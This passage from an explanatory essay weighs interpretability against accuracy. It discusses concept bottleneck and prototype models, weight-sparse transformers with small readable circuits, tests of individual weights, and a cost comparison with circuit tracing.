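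The final sum in a prototype network is easy to follow, but the earlier layers that produce the lists of numbers are as hard to read as those in any other network. Two patches may be close because of their shape, their colour or a texture that a person would not notice, and a reader cannot tell which from the two pictures. Whether a prototype network is interpretable therefore depends on whether the reader needs to know why it treats two patches as similar.

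A concept model first predicts features that people have named, such as a red wing or a curved beak, and then predicts the species from those features alone. If it uses only a yes or no for each feature, and two equally common species have the same named features, it must give both species the same answer. It will then be wrong about at least half of those birds, no matter how many photographs it is trained on. An unrestricted network could tell the species apart by a detail that nobody named. Because the labels have no noise, nothing reduces the concept model's loss of accuracy.

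The builder can recover some accuracy by letting the model pass on probabilities. A score of 0.91 for "red wing" might then indicate one species and 0.94 the other, although both birds' wings are equally red. The score now carries information that its name does not describe, so a reader who takes the name literally will misunderstand the prediction. The model has become more accurate but less interpretable, even though it still looks like a list of familiar concepts.

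### Language models with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the form of a whole language model. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections for a person to follow.

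They measured interpretability with twenty simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when the rest of the network was held at its average activity. The circuits in sparse models were about sixteen times smaller than those in dense (ordinary) models that predicted code equally well.

One circuit, with only twelve nodes and nine connections, selects a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of quoted text. One neuron detects the opening quotation mark, another registers its type, and an attention layer copies the type to the end of the quoted text. A second circuit counts nested brackets by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute this average and cause a mistake, which a test confirmed. Long lists also caused the mistake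 in dense models of similar ability. Studying a readable model can thus reveal faults in unreadable ones, at least when both have learned similar methods.

With the total number of weights fixed, making a model sparser improved interpretability but worsened its predictions. This is a real trade-off, and it fits the earlier analysis of approximation error. Training text is plentiful, so restricting the model does little to prevent overfitting and mostly excludes good models. Making the network larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both predictions and interpretability. Builders can therefore gain interpretability without losing accuracy by using more computing power, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to keep the models interpretable beyond tens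 of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce a leading language model.

A small circuit for one task does not make the whole network readable. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single weights. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. One such rule picked out words like "called" and "shouted". A weight passed only if its rule also worked on new text. In a sparse model, 9.6% of the non-zero weights passed, compared with 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture. In one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models, 15% passed. Sparsity helps, but most non-zero weights in the sparse models still had no short rule that passed the test. Even a rule that predicts when a weight matters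 does not fully explain what the weight does.

Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its internal activity and the dense model's at each layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the text with a single quotation mark rose steeply. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

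A bridged sparse model is again a surrogate, because it is trained to agree with a particular dense network. As with any surrogate, it may not work in the same way as the original. The results are preliminary and come from four-layer models, but they suggest a way to study narrow behaviour, such as refusals, without the computation needed to make an entire leading model sparse.

### Comparing the costs

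| | Circuit tracing | Weight-sparse training |
|---|---|---|
| Model that people go on using | the original | the sparse model |
| Main reported cost | a different next token on 50% of selected prompts | 100–1,000 times the computing power for similar ability |
| Evidence of readability | useful insight for about a quarter of prompts | circuits about 16 times smaller on 20 tasks |
| Models studied | up to Claude 3.5 Haiku | small models of Python code |

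These figures cannot establish which approach gives up less, because the 50% measures disagreement with another model, while the extra computing power is what a sparse model needs to predict real text equally well. Circuit tracing does not reduce Claude 3.5 Haiku's abilities, since users still get the original model, but researchers understand that model only in part. Users of a sparse model get the model that the researchers studied, along with any loss of ability or speed that comes from its sparsity.

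Circuit tracing also needs extra computing power, though mostly only once per model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that fitting a transcoder would take about 210 hours on one high-end H100 chip for a model with two billion parameters, and about 3,800 hours for one with nine billion. The measures of readability also differ. One counts active features and the other counts connections, and there is no way to convert between them. A fairer comparison would train a sparse and a dense model on the same text, fit a transcoder to the dense one, and test how well people could predict each model's behaviour from its explanation.

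Such a test would not settle how much understanding is enough. In AIhub's August 2026 interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin says of large language models that "we don't know what interpretability means for them". But Rudin accepts black boxes where a person can correct the output, as when software outlines organs in a medical image. Gao and colleagues also concede that small circuits do not fully capture what people mean by interpretability.

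Nobody can test whether an interpretable language model must be less accurate without an agreed definition of "interpretable", because the answer depends on which models belong to the simple class G. Researchers can still test particular restrictions, such as allowing only one weight in a thousand to be non-zero. Gao and colleagues also raise the possibility that capable models perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture. If so, any class of models simple enough for people to follow would exclude every model that does those tasks well, and more computing power would not help.
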